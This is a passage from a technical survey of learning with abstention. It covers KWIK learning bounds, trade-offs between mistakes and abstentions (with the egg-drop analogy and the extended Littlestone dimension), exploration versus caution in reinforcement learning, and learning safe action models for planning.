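tosses and use the observed share of heads from then on. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 5 percent, that is 185 tosses. An accuracy of 0.05 takes four times as many.

Noise has a much greater effect on linear functions. Li and colleagues' algorithm predicts with the least-squares estimate, the weights that best fit the data. It abstains unless the earlier observations are numerous enough, and similar enough to the new input, to make the estimate reliable there. Its bound on the number of abstentions grows as d³/ε⁴, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For the vehicle's three features and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 270,000, while three abstentions are enough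 without noise. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) presents an algorithm that needs fewer observations and less computation. Balsubramani reports that the bound improves to about d/ε², or 300 by the same rough calculation, if the adversary has to fix all its inputs in advance.

### Combining learners

Li and colleagues also show how to build KWIK learners out of simpler ones. Suppose the true function belongs to one of k classes, and each class has its own KWIK learner. The union algorithm runs all the learners and predicts only when they all make the same prediction. It abstains only when a learner abstains or two disagree, and after each disagreement it discards at least one learner. Without noise, the number of times it abstains is therefore at most the sum of the learners' separate bounds plus k − 1.

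For example, one learner might model the output as the distance from the input to an unknown number, and another as a straight-line function of the input. Each needs two observations. After observing that 2 gives 2 and 8 gives 4, the first learner calculates that the unknown number is 4, and the second fits a line with slope 1/3. For an input of 1, they predict 3 and 5/3, so the union algorithm abstains. It then observes 3 and discards the straight-line learner. It has abstained three times, within the bound of five.

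Other rules divide a problem into parts and assign a learner to each. Reinforcement learning often models the world as a Markov decision process, in which the agent's current state and action determine the probability of each next state. Each of these probabilities is like the bias of a coin. With ten states and two actions, there are 200 of them. For the whole model to have a failure probability of δ, each estimate can have one of only δ/200. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 5 percent, this raises the number of observations per probability from 185 to 450. Each step gives an observation for all ten next-state probabilities of one state-action pair, so the agent needs 450 visits to each of the twenty pairs, or 9,000 steps.

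If a state consists of many separate facts, a separate learner can predict each fact, and the combined learner abstains if any of them does. Li and colleagues extend this to cases where the learner doesn't know in advance which facts influence which others. Their learner treats each possible pattern of influence as a separate class and chooses between them with a noise-tolerant version of the union algorithm.

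### KWIK and mistake-bound learning

KWIK combines features of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning and mistake-bound learning. In mistake-bound learning, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1987, the learner has to predict every time, and the guarantee limits its total number of mistakes.

| Model | Source of the cases | When the learner sees the correct answer | What the guarantee limits |
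|---|---|---|---|
| PAC | A fixed distribution | In an initial sample | The share of later cases it gets wrong |
| Mistake-bound | An adversary | After each mistake | The total number of mistakes |
| KWIK | An adversary | After each abstention | The total number of abstentions, with no inaccurate predictions |

*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as a setting where a wrong prediction carries an infinite penalty and an abstention a finite one. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) treats KWIK and mistake-bound learning as two ends of a range, where learners in between may make some mistakes and sometimes abstain.

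Any KWIK learner for yes-or-no questions can be turned into a mistake-bound learner. Suppose the KWIK learner abstains at most B times. A second learner copies its predictions and guesses whenever it abstains. After each guess, the second learner sees the correct answer and passes it to the KWIK learner, which continues as it would after an abstention. The copied predictions are all correct, so the second learner makes at most B mistakes. If the KWIK learner has a failure probability of δ, this mistake bound has the same failure probability.

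The reverse doesn't hold. A counterexample is the class of functions that output "yes" for exactly one of 2ⁿ inputs. A mistake-bound learner that guesses "no" until it is wrong makes at most one mistake, because that mistake identifies the special input.

A KWIK learner has to be sure of each "no". Suppose an adversary presents one new input after another, and the answer is always "no". As long as at least two inputs are untried, the special input could be the current one or a different one. The learner's records are the same in both cases, so either prediction could be wrong. It must therefore abstain until only one input is left, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 abstentions. For n = 20, that is 1,048,575 to avoid a single mistake. Allowing a 5 percent failure probability hardly helps, because if the special input is equally likely to be any of them, a learner that predicts "no" without proof on more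 than 5 percent of inputs fails too often.

Conjunctions show the same gap. The elimination algorithm from the drug example makes at most n + 1 mistakes on n fluents, because its first wrong "no" shortens the list from 2n literals to n, and each later mistake removes at least one more literal. With twenty fluents, it makes at most 21 mistakes, but a KWIK learner might abstain more than a million times, because a conjunction can be true in only one state, which could be any of them.

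### A dimension for KWIK

Li and colleagues asked whether a single number determines how hard a class is to learn in their model, as the VC dimension does for random cases. The eluder dimension, which researchers developed to analyse exploration, largely answers this question. For yes-or-no questions, it is the length of the longest sequence of cases in which, for each case, some hypothesis agrees with the true one on all earlier cases but differs on that one. A learner that relies on its version space abstains on every case in such a sequence, and no learner that must never be wrong can do better. Without noise, the KWIK bound is therefore the eluder dimension for the least favourable true hypothesis.

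For numerical outputs, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses the eluder dimension to bound how often the range of plausible predictions can be wider than ε. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) reports that this dimension is at most |H| − 1 for a finite class, which matches the enumeration bound, and at most on the order of d log(1/ε) for linear functions of d inputs.

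The eluder dimension can also be enormous for functions that look simple. A ReLU neuron, a basic component of neural networks, outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. For a single such neuron, the eluder dimension is exponential in the number of inputs. The neuron can be zero everywhere except on a thin cap at the edge of the input space, so observing zeros elsewhere doesn't determine its output on the cap. The same geometry made certainty so hard to reach for linear classifiers.

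*Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) relates the eluder dimension of yes-or-no classes to the threshold dimension and to the star number, which determines how quickly a learner becomes certain when cases are random. The threshold dimension is the length of the longest list of cases that the class can split at any point, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. Dose thresholds have a star number of 2 but an infinite threshold dimension, which explains why a learner becomes certain about them quickly when doses are random but may never do so when an adversary chooses the doses.

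### Exploring the unknown or avoiding it

When a KWIK learner doesn't know what an action will do, it only reports that it doesn't know. The agent using the learner still has to decide whether to take the action.

In reinforcement learning, an agent usually tries an action whose effect it can't yet predict. The R-max algorithm, published by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2002, counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state. Until the count is high enough, it assumes that the action leads to the greatest possible reward. KWIK-Rmax generalizes this by replacing the counts with any KWIK learner. The agent builds a model of the world from the learner's predictions, and wherever the learner outputs ⊥ ("I don't know"), the model assigns the maximum reward. The agent then plans with this model and acts. If it takes an action whose result the learner couldn't predict, the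 learner receives the observed result, and the agent plans again.

This works because the model's value estimates for unknown actions are never too low. If the agent's plan uses only known actions, it must be close to the best possible plan, since no other plan scored higher even with unknown actions overvalued. If the plan leads to an unknown action, the agent will probably soon reach it and learn something, and the KWIK bound limits how often that can happen. The agent therefore behaves much worse than the best policy on only a limited number of steps.

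A cautious agent responds to "I don't know" in the opposite way, by treating every unknown action as forbidden. To compare the two policies in the vehicle example, suppose that no weight can be negative and the vehicle will make 100 trips. After the first trip, on the middle route, both agents know that the first weight is 1 and the other two add up to 2, so the cost of the top route must be between 12 and 16.

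The cautious agent stays on the middle route for all 100 trips, for a total cost of 1,300. The exploring agent assumes the top route has the lowest possible cost, 12, and takes it on the second trip. If the cost is 12, the exploring agent keeps to that route and its total is 1,201, which is 99 less than the cautious agent's. If the cost is 16, it goes back to the middle route after one trip and its total is 1,303, which is 3 more than the cautious agent's.

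The comparison changes if the top route crosses an untested bridge that might collapse. The exploring agent would still assume the best and drive onto the bridge on its second trip, and if the bridge gave way, it could make no more trips. The cautious agent would never cross and would keep taking the route that totals 13, even if the bridge was sound.

Exploration therefore assumes that a bad result does limited harm and that the agent can continue afterwards. This assumption is easy to miss in the standard guarantee for R-max, which compares the agent at each step with the best policy from its current state. Once the vehicle is at the bottom of the river, no policy can do anything useful, so the agent counts as optimal from then on. Liaw and Plaut (2026) observe in *Learning When Not to Learn* that nearly all theory of sequential decisions assumes errors are recoverable, for example by bounding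 rewards. They study an agent that can either abstain for a reward of zero or commit to an existing policy with unbounded rewards.

The cautious agent has to assume that refraining is safe and loses little, as it does for a vehicle with another route. It also loses the benefit of the KWIK bound. With three features, the learner should abstain at most three times, but only if it sees the answer after each abstention. An agent that stays off the bridge doesn't find out whether the bridge would have held, so the learner will answer ⊥ about it on all 99 remaining trips and any after that.

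The bound applies to a cautious agent only if the answer arrives some other way, such as from other drivers' records or from a supervisor who answers questions. Sometimes the answer arrives by itself, as in Blanchard and colleagues' example of a processor that predicts which branch of a program will run next and starts work on it early. If the processor abstains, it only has to wait briefly for the program to evaluate the condition, which reveals the correct branch.

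Blanchard and colleagues also study censored feedback, in which the learner sees the correct answer only when it makes a prediction. A clinic is in this position if it learns how a drug works only from the patients it treats. A learner that predicts only when certain learns nothing in this setting, because all the hypotheses in its version space already gave the same answer in every case where it sees the result. Blanchard and colleagues design learners that keep nearly the same guarantees as with full feedback by sometimes predicting without certainty.

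### Later results

Several later papers show that other kinds of learning depend on KWIK. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. *Large-Scale Bandit Problems and KWIK Learning* (Abernethy, Amin and colleagues, 2013) shows how to solve bandit problems with very many options by using a KWIK learner to learn the unknown function that the rewards follow. It also proves that weaker kinds of supervised learning in general can't replace the KWIK learner.

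*Fairness in Learning* (2016) finds a similar dependence in algorithms that choose between people, such as loan applicants. Its fairness rule lets an algorithm give one applicant a better chance than another only if the first applicant's true expected reward is higher. To obey this rule with high probability, an algorithm has to treat applicants equally until it has good evidence of a difference. The paper turns any such algorithm with low losses into a KWIK learner. To predict an unknown reward, the learner presents the fair algorithm with imaginary choices between an option with that reward and options with fixed rewards of 0, ε, 2ε and so on up to 1. It uses the fair algorithm's preferences to estimate the unknown reward, and abstains if they don't locate it closely enough. If rewards follow an unknown conjunction, a KWIK learner needs exponentially many abstentions, so a fair algorithm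 may need exponentially many rounds before its average loss is small.

Bayesian methods can meet the KWIK requirements too. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, derive high-probability limits on the errors of a Bayesian program that predicts the next symbol in a sequence. They use these limits to turn the program into a KWIK learner whose bounds match the best known at the time.

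More recent work tries to avoid the huge KWIK bounds by weakening the adversary. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), Goel, Hanneke and colleagues point out that a KWIK bound can be as large as the number of possible inputs because an adversary may choose every input. They introduced the mixed stream of random and inserted cases that Edelman and Goel later studied, in which only abstentions on random cases count. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) notes that the learner can't calculate its own score because it never finds out which of its abstentions counted.

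Even in this milder setting, a learner that is almost never wrong may have to abstain very often. Yu and Blanchard prove that for one class with a VC dimension of one, any learner that doesn't know the distribution of the random cases has an adversary against which either its expected number of mistakes over the whole run is at least 1/32 or it abstains on random cases in at least half of all rounds. A learner that is never wrong must therefore abstain that often against some adversary.

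A learner that knows the distribution and accepts a few mistakes can do far better. Blanchard and colleagues (2026) prove that it makes at most d log(1 + T)/log(4/3) mistakes over T rounds, where d is the VC dimension, and abstains on at most two random cases on average. For a million rounds and a VC dimension of one, that is at most 48 mistakes. This settled a question from Goel and colleagues, whose own bound grew with d².

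Dose thresholds show how the method works. Suppose random doses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the learner knows that the threshold lies somewhere in a gap between two doses it has seen. A KWIK learner abstains on every dose in the gap. The new learner guesses while the gap is wide, choosing the answer that would put the threshold in the larger part of the gap. If the guess is wrong, the threshold is in the smaller part, so each mistake at least halves the gap. Twenty mistakes narrow it to less than a millionth of the range. By then a random dose hardly ever falls inside the gap, so almost any dose that does must come from the adversary, and the learner can abstain on it without penalty.

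## How a few permitted mistakes reduce abstention

A KWIK learner has to abstain even when 999 of its 1,000 remaining hypotheses agree, because the other one could be true. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Amin Sayedi, Morteza Zadimoghaddam and Avrim Blum relax this rule by allowing the learner up to k wrong predictions over a run. The learner sees the correct answer after every round, and an adversary still picks the cases. With k = 0, this is the KWIK setting for yes-or-no questions, where a learner with 1,000 hypotheses may have to abstain 999 times.

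Suppose the learner may make one mistake. For each new case, it counts how many of the remaining hypotheses predict "yes" and how many predict "no". If the smaller group has fewer than √1,000 members, or about 32, the learner predicts what the larger group predicts. Otherwise it abstains. Every abstention then removes at least 32 hypotheses, so the learner can abstain at most 31 times before the mistake. If a prediction is wrong, only the smaller group survives, and the learner finishes with the enumeration algorithm, which needs fewer than 32 further abstentions. The total is at most 2√1,000 abstentions, or about 63.

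### The egg-dropping puzzle

The learner can do better by adjusting the cutoff as it goes. Sayedi and colleagues take the right adjustment from a well-known puzzle. The goal is to find the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall, using a few identical eggs and as few drops as possible in the worst case. Someone with one egg has to start at the first floor and go up one floor at a time, but a second egg makes it possible to skip floors.

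Let F(t, e) be the largest number of possible answers that t drops and e eggs can tell apart. The first drop splits the answers into two groups. If the egg breaks, t − 1 drops and e − 1 eggs have to settle the rest, and if it survives, t − 1 drops and e eggs do. So

F(t, e) = F(t − 1, e − 1) + F(t − 1, e),

and F is 1 when there are no drops or no eggs left. For two eggs this gives F(t, 2) = 1 + t + t(t − 1)/2. A building with 1,000 floors has 1,001 possible answers, since an egg might break even from the first floor. With two eggs, 44 drops can tell apart 991 answers and 45 drops can tell apart 1,036, so the puzzle takes 45 drops. The first is from floor 45 and, if the egg survives, the second is from floor 89. With three eggs, 19 drops are enough.

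A learner with k permitted mistakes is like a person with k + 1 eggs in the egg-drop puzzle, who must find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Each round separates a small group of possibilities from the rest. The round either uses up an abstention and rules that group out, or uses up a mistake and leaves only that group. A learner with no mistakes left has to abstain whenever its hypotheses disagree, just as a person with one egg left has to test the floors one at a time from the bottom.

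The match isn't perfect, because the person with the eggs chooses the floor, whereas the adversary chooses the learner's cases. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, give the exact figures. They count every round in which the learner either errs or abstains. With n hypotheses, an adversary can force t such rounds only if

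1 + t + C(t, 2) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ n,

where C(t, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from t. If the hypotheses are thresholds, such as possible dose limits, the adversary can always force that many. For 1,000 thresholds the formula gives:

| Mistakes permitted | Most rounds with a mistake or an abstention | Abstentions among them if the learner uses all its mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 999 |
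| 1 | 44 | 43 |
| 2 | 18 | 16 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 |

The halving algorithm achieves the result in the last row. It never abstains and always predicts what most of the remaining hypotheses predict, so each mistake removes at least half of them. Nine mistakes are enough to reduce 1,000 hypotheses to one, but 1,024 hypotheses could take ten.

Nearly all of the reduction comes from permitting the first mistake, which removes 955 of the 999 rounds. The second removes another 26, and the fifth to ninth together remove only one. In the bar with twenty patrons, which has 380 hypotheses, the same formula gives a limit of 27 rounds with one mistake and 13 with two, down from 379 with none.

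Counting hypotheses is impractical when there are billions of them, but some classes allow a shortcut. Suppose any of twenty ingredients could be a culprit, and a patient reacts to a mixture if it contains at least one culprit. The learner sorts the ingredients into culprits, harmless ones and undecided ones. If a mixture contains no known culprit and exactly one undecided ingredient, the learner abstains, and the outcome shows whether that ingredient is a culprit. If the mixture contains no known culprit and two or more undecided ingredients, the learner predicts a reaction. When that prediction is wrong, all the ingredients in the mixture must be harmless, so each mistake settles at least two undecided ingredients. A run with M mistakes therefore has at most 20 − 2M abstentions. A learner that always answers may make twenty mistakes on this problem, so this one does better in the worst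 case whenever an abstention is less harmful than a mistake.

### The extended Littlestone dimension

For most classes, the formula for n hypotheses gives only an upper limit on abstentions, because it ignores how the hypotheses are related. For example, if exactly one input has the answer "yes", one permitted mistake makes abstention unnecessary. Zhang and Chaudhuri define a measure that gives the exact number of abstentions for each class.

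The measure extends Littlestone's, which uses a tree to describe an adversary's plan. Each branching point is a case, its two branches are the possible answers, and each endpoint is a hypothesis that fits all the answers leading to it. Starting at the top, the adversary presents a case, gives the answer opposite to the learner's prediction, and follows that answer's branch to the next case. If every path has length d, the learner makes d mistakes. The Littlestone dimension is the greatest such d.

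When the learner abstains, the adversary has no prediction to contradict, so its plan must also specify which answer to give after an abstention. In an extended tree, each case has two solid edges, one for each answer the adversary might give after a wrong prediction, and one dashed edge for the answer it gives after an abstention. The dashed edge leads to the same place as one of the solid edges. A tree is (k, m)-difficult if every path from top to bottom with at most k solid edges has at least m edges in total. The extended Littlestone dimension for k mistakes is the largest m for which a (k, m)-difficult tree exists.

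Suppose the highest safe dose of a drug is 1, 2, 3 or 4 units. An adversary can ask about doses 2, 3 and 4 in turn and answer "safe" after every abstention. Each answer rules out only one possible limit, so a learner that may not make mistakes abstains three times. A learner that may make one mistake can predict "safe" for dose 2. The adversary has to answer "unsafe" to make this prediction wrong, which leaves only the limit of 1 and ends the game after one round. The adversary does better against this learner by starting with dose 3, because two limits remain after either answer and it can force a second round. The dimension is therefore 3 for k = 0 and 2 for k = 1, where k is the number of permitted mistakes.

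Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that this dimension is the smallest total of mistakes and abstentions that any deterministic learner can guarantee while making at most k mistakes. For each disputed case, the learner that achieves this total works out how many further rounds the adversary could force after each possible response ("yes", "no" or "I don't know") and picks the response with the lowest number. Once k reaches the ordinary Littlestone dimension, the two dimensions are equal.

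The definition also works for infinite classes, where the limit on t comes from comparing the same sum of binomial coefficients with the number of different answer sequences the hypotheses can produce along a tree of t cases. If there are infinitely many kinds of patient and at most three of them react to a drug, a learner with two permitted mistakes may have to abstain forever, but a third permitted mistake means it never has to abstain, because it can predict "no reaction" until it has found all three. For thresholds that can be any number between 0 and 1, no finite number of permitted mistakes is enough.

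Exceptions to the hypotheses have a similar effect. Suppose the answers follow one of the hypotheses except on up to l cases. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that a learner allowed fewer than l mistakes may have to abstain an unlimited number of times, even if it has only one hypothesis, because any new case could be an exception.

### Putting a price on each

A limit on mistakes suits a learner that can tolerate only a fixed number of them. In other settings it is more natural to assign penalties to mistakes and abstentions and minimize the total. Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Abstentions*, set a penalty of up to 1 for a wrong prediction and a fixed penalty c, between 0 and 1, for an abstention. If the more likely answer is wrong with probability p and the penalty for an error is 1, predicting that answer incurs an average penalty of p, so abstaining is better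 when p is greater than c.

The learner doesn't know these probabilities. In each round it chooses one of K experts, each with a rule for predicting and a rule for abstaining. If it abstains, it doesn't see the correct answer. Even against an adversary, one of the algorithms keeps the expected total loss over T rounds within √(2(c² + 1)T ln K) of the best expert's. With 2,000 experts, 10,000 rounds and c = 0.2, the bound is about 398, or 0.04 per round.

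Missing answers can mislead a learner that compares experts by their past losses. Suppose one expert abstains on all high doses, while another always predicts and is poor on low doses but excellent on high ones. After a run of low doses, the first has the better record, so the learner follows it. The learner then abstains on high doses, sees no answers there, and never discovers that the second expert is better. For randomly drawn cases, Cortes and colleagues limit this bias by sharing information between two experts only if one rarely abstains where the other predicts. In tests on ten datasets, their method had lower losses than the alternatives that also saw no answer after abstaining, and it abstained less often as c rose.

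Assigning penalties to abstentions and mistakes also shows when a learner should never guess. Let the penalty be 1 for an abstention and C for a mistake, and take the 1,000 thresholds again. A learner that never errs has a total penalty of at most 999. Allowing one mistake changes this bound to C + 43, which is lower if C is below 956. Allowing two changes it to 2C + 16, which is lower still if C is below 27. Once C reaches 999, a single mistake is penalized as much as all the abstentions of the learner that never errs, so guessing can't improve the guarantee. This cutoff grows without limit as the class gets larger, so only an infinite penalty for mistakes, as in KWIK, rules out guessing for every class.

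### Feedback only after abstaining

*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) keeps KWIK's rule that the learner sees the correct answer only after abstaining. Its example is a battery-powered sensor that can classify a case itself or abstain by sending it to an accurate model on a server, which provides the answer.

Unlike Li and colleagues, they don't assume that some hypothesis is right about everything. The sensor's simple models may be unable to handle certain cases, so it may always have to abstain on those. They therefore compare the learner with the best of N classifiers in hindsight, meaning the one that abstains least among those that never err. They want the learner to make few mistakes without abstaining much more often than that classifier.

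A learner that predicts whenever it can may never detect that it is relying on a bad classifier. Gangrade and colleagues' basic algorithm prevents this by abstaining at random. It keeps every classifier with no observed mistakes. If they all give the same response, it gives that response. If they differ, it abstains with probability p, receives the correct answer, and discards the classifiers that were wrong. With probability 1 − p, it instead makes a prediction that at least one of them supports.

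With p = 0.1 percent, a million rounds include at most about 1,000 extra abstentions on average. A bad classifier can make about 1,000 mistakes before the algorithm detects it, and the bound on total mistakes also grows with the number of classifiers. Doubling p would double the extra abstentions and halve the mistakes a bad classifier can make before detection. Over T rounds, the learner can have on the order of T^μ mistakes and T^(1−μ) extra abstentions for any μ between 0 and 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on these powers of T, even when the cases are random.

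They also tested a version of the method with 600 classifiers on image recognition and gas detection. In the gas task, the classifiers used eight sensors, and when the learner abstained, it received the output of a model that used all sixteen. All 600 classifiers made errors, so the learner discarded one only after too many. The learner made slightly more mistakes than the most accurate classifier in hindsight, but abstained about as often or less.

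### Inserted cases in a random stream

The trade-off between mistakes and abstentions is different again in Goel and colleagues' setting, where the stream mixes random and inserted cases and abstentions count only on the random ones. There, a learner of dose thresholds can act only when it is certain and still abstain, on average, on at most 2 ln T random cases in T rounds, or about 28 in a million rounds.

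Goel and colleagues show that insisting on certainty can fail even in a simple case. Suppose a drug works within up to two separate dose ranges, and the second range is so narrow that random doses almost never fall in it. Until the learner has found both, any new dose might lie in the undiscovered range or in a gap between the two, so a learner that requires certainty abstains on every dose it hasn't already seen. A simpler learner looks at the nearest recorded dose on each side. If the drug worked at both or failed at both, the learner predicts the same result, and otherwise it abstains. Every mistake reveals a new range or gap. With up to d ranges, this learner makes at most d mistakes, and its abstentions on random cases grow only as d log T.

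The general method works for any class with finite VC dimension d, but the learner must know the distribution of the random cases. It measures uncertainty by the probability that the remaining hypotheses can label k fresh random cases in every possible way. For each new case, the learner calculates what this probability would be after a "yes" and after a "no". If both answers would leave at least 60 percent of the current probability, the learner abstains. Otherwise it predicts the answer that would leave more, so a mistake removes at least 40 percent. Both values are rarely that high for a random case, so the learner rarely abstains on one. The learner starts with k = d and moves to a smaller k whenever the probability becomes very low. It makes at most d² ln T mistakes and abstains on at most 6d random cases on average. For d = 5 and a million rounds, these bounds are about 345 mistakes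 and 30 abstentions.

Blanchard and colleagues got their better bound by combining the probabilities for all values of k into one weighted sum, so the count of mistakes doesn't start again each time k changes. The weights depend on a number β, which sets the balance between at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes and an average of at most 2T/β abstentions on random cases. For d = 5 and a million rounds, three choices of β give:

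| β | Most mistakes | Average abstentions on random cases, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 160 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 240 | 2 |

Every 80 further mistakes divide the number of abstentions by a hundred.

When the learner doesn't know the distribution, allowing mistakes reduces abstentions by much less. The learner can't simply estimate the distribution from its records, because the adversary can fill them with copies of a single case. Yu and Blanchard gave the first guarantee for every class with finite VC dimension, in which mistakes and abstentions on random cases both grow roughly as T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues improved this to order T^α mistakes and order dT^(1−α) abstentions, for any 0 ≤ α < 1, and proved that no learner can do better by more than a constant factor. When mistakes and abstentions are balanced equally, their total is of order √(dT), which is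 on the scale of 2,000 for d = 5 and a million rounds.

Both results assume that the adversary chooses its insertions in advance. Blanchard and colleagues get similar rates, but with larger factors, for linear classifiers and other structured classes when the adversary reacts to the learner.

A 2025 master's thesis, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, corrects inaccuracies in Goel and colleagues' proofs and revises their algorithm. It also extends the setting to thresholds with noisy answers, where the learner can't discard a hypothesis after a single contrary answer and so has to decide how much evidence is enough.

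### Whether the learner survives its mistake

All these savings come from what the learner does after a mistake. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 possible limits for the safe dose of a drug, all equally likely, and raises the dose one step at a time. At each step, the next dose is unsafe under only one of the remaining limits, so a learner with one permitted mistake predicts "safe" every time. Its first prediction is right with probability 99.9 percent, but the clinic keeps raising the dose until it exceeds the limit. The learner avoids a mistake only if the true limit is the highest of the 1,000, so the chance that it eventually errs is also 99.9 percent.

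If the result is a rash that clears up in a day, the clinic has done well, because it now knows the exact limit and has had one rash instead of up to 999 abstentions. But if the first reaction closes the clinic, the learner finds the limit when it can no longer treat anyone. With 100,000 patients still to come, closing early is far worse than abstaining 999 times.

jessicat (2016), in *Reliable prediction*, makes a similar criticism of most statistical learning theory, arguing that its bounds aren't good enough for realistic settings where a single mistaken prediction can cause a catastrophe. In the clinic that closes after one reaction, a guarantee of at most one mistake offers no more protection than a guarantee of at most nine. The learner has to meet the KWIK standard of no mistakes at all, and accept up to 999 abstentions.

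## Action models that allow only guaranteed steps

Each action in a plan starts from the state that the previous action left, so one wrong prediction can spoil every later step. Stern and Juba therefore allow no wrong predictions at any step. Their learner builds an action model from records of successful plans. The model leaves out every step whose result can't be determined from the records, so any ordinary planner can use it without a special method for handling uncertainty.

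### Safe and complete models

Write pre_M(a) for the set of literals that a model M requires before action a, and a_M(s) for the state that M predicts after an agent takes a in state s. Let M* be the true model. M is safe if, for every state s and every action a,

if pre_M(a) ⊆ s, then pre_M*(a) ⊆ s and a_M(s) = a_M*(s).

In words, whenever the learned model permits an action, the agent really can take it, and the result is exactly the predicted state.

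Aineto and Scala express the same property in terms of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. A model is safe (they say "sound") if it permits only transitions that the true model permits, and complete if it permits all of them.

Any plan found with a safe action model will reach its goal. Suppose the plan has three actions. The agent can take the first, and it leads to the predicted state. The second action starts from that state, so it also works as predicted, and so does the third, which ends in a state where the goal holds. This argument doesn't depend on the goal or the starting state, so, as Mordoch and colleagues point out, a single safe model gives valid plans for every problem in the same domain. The model can also be learned without information about the goals of the recorded plans.

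A complete model, by contrast, allows every plan that really works. If a planner proves that the model offers no way to reach the goal, then no way exists. But a plan it finds may fail.

A model can fit every record and still be unsafe. Juba and colleagues give the example of a model with all the right effects but no preconditions. It is consistent with any collection of successful plans, but it would let an agent unload a package from a truck that is somewhere else.

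### Learning from successes

The algorithm for learning safe models is called SAM, for "safe action model". It rests on three rules, which assume accurate records and effects that don't depend on circumstances:

- A literal that was false before the action is not a precondition.
- A literal that was false after the action is not an effect.
- A literal that was false before the action and true after it is an effect.

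Like the elimination algorithm, SAM learns preconditions by starting with every literal and deleting those that the first rule excludes. For effects, it starts with none and adds those that the third rule establishes. It doesn't need the second rule because it never adds an effect without proof.

One example is the action of driving a truck from a depot to a shop. The state has four fluents: whether the truck is at the depot, whether it is at the shop, whether a package is aboard, and whether the engine is warm. In reality, the drive requires only that the truck is at the depot. It moves the truck to the shop and leaves the engine warm. The learner sees two drives, both of which began with the engine already warm.

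| Record | Before | After | Learned preconditions | Learned effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | All eight literals | None |
| Drive with a package | At depot, not at shop, package aboard, engine warm | Not at depot, at shop, package aboard, engine warm | At depot, not at shop, package aboard, engine warm | Not at depot, at shop |
| Drive without a package | At depot, not at shop, no package, engine warm | Not at depot, at shop, no package, engine warm | At depot, not at shop, engine warm | Not at depot, at shop |

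The second drive shows that the package doesn't matter. The learned model still wrongly requires a warm engine and fails to list warming the engine as an effect. But it is safe because it allows the drive only when the engine is already warm, so the engine is warm at the end whether or not driving warms it.

The general proof works the same way. As in the elimination algorithm, all the true preconditions stay on the list. SAM adds an effect only if a record shows it, so all the learned effects are real. If SAM missed a real effect, that literal must have been true before the action in every record, since otherwise some record would have shown it change. The literal is therefore still a learned precondition, so it is already true whenever the learned model allows the action, and making it true again changes nothing.

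If a driver later sets out with a cold engine and arrives with a warm one, SAM corrects both errors by moving the literal "engine warm" from the preconditions to the effects. The unnecessary precondition "not at shop" remains, but it is harmless because a truck at the depot is never also at the shop.

### From one truck to all trucks

In this form, the algorithm learns about each truck and each pair of places separately, so a model learned for one fleet cannot be applied to a larger one. Juba and colleagues extended the algorithm to lifted actions, which have parameters. An action such as Move(truck, from, to) has one set of preconditions and effects for all trucks and places, and these can refer only to the action's parameters.

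With this restriction, a learner needs much less data. In Juba and colleagues' delivery example, the location of a package can't affect Move, because no package is among its parameters. A single trajectory in which a truck drives from A to B and then to C is enough to learn Move completely. Three short trajectories, with eight transitions in all, are enough to learn Move, Load and Unload. A learner that treated every combination of objects as a separate action would need at least ten transitions, one for each combination they count.

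The basic version assumes that an action's parameters all refer to different objects. Suppose an action takes two boxes, and in the only record, both parameters refer to the same box, which gains a stamp. The action might stamp the first box, the second or both, so a safe model can permit it on two different boxes only if both already have stamps. Suppose a second record shows the action on two different boxes, where the first already has a stamp and the second doesn't, and nothing changes. The action therefore doesn't stamp the second box, so it must stamp the first. Juba and colleagues' extended algorithm makes such inferences, then creates a separate version of the action for each situation in which the effects are certain. The number of versions can grow exponentially with the number of unresolved possibilities.

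### How many trajectories a learner needs

SAM never permits a wrong step, so the number of records affects only how many problems the planner can solve. Juba and colleagues assume that the recorded problems and the new ones come from the same distribution and that all of them are solvable. Let N be the number of ways to fill the places in a fluent with parameters of an action, added up over all pairs of fluents and actions. If the learner has at least

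(1/ε) × (2N ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

trajectories, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model is enough to solve all but a fraction ε of new problems.

In the delivery example, N is 6, so 324 trajectories are enough for ε = δ = 5 percent. This value of N leaves out the fluent for the package's location, although the descriptions of Load and Unload use it. Including it raises N to 8 and the bound to 412 trajectories.

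If the fluents and actions have no parameters, N is the number of fluents multiplied by the number of actions. With twenty fluents and ten actions, the bound is 8,849 trajectories. With forty fluents it is 17,638, about twice as many, even though the number of possible states rises from a million to a trillion.

The bound grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of possible models. For each of the N combinations, the preconditions may include the fluent, its negation or neither, and so may the effects. This gives 3^(2N) models. Call a model inadequate if it forbids some step in more than a fraction ε of trajectories. SAM can return an inadequate model only if no recorded trajectory contains a step that the model forbids, since any such step would have removed the precondition responsible. Like the elimination algorithm, SAM has to be correct only when it answers "yes",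 so the same calculation gives the bound, with 3^(2N) models in place of the conjunctions. The logarithm of 3^(2N) is 2N ln 3, which grows in proportion to N.

If the model is adequate, it allows every step of the plan the original planner would have produced for at least a fraction 1 − ε of new problems. The new planner can therefore find at least that plan for those problems, given enough time.

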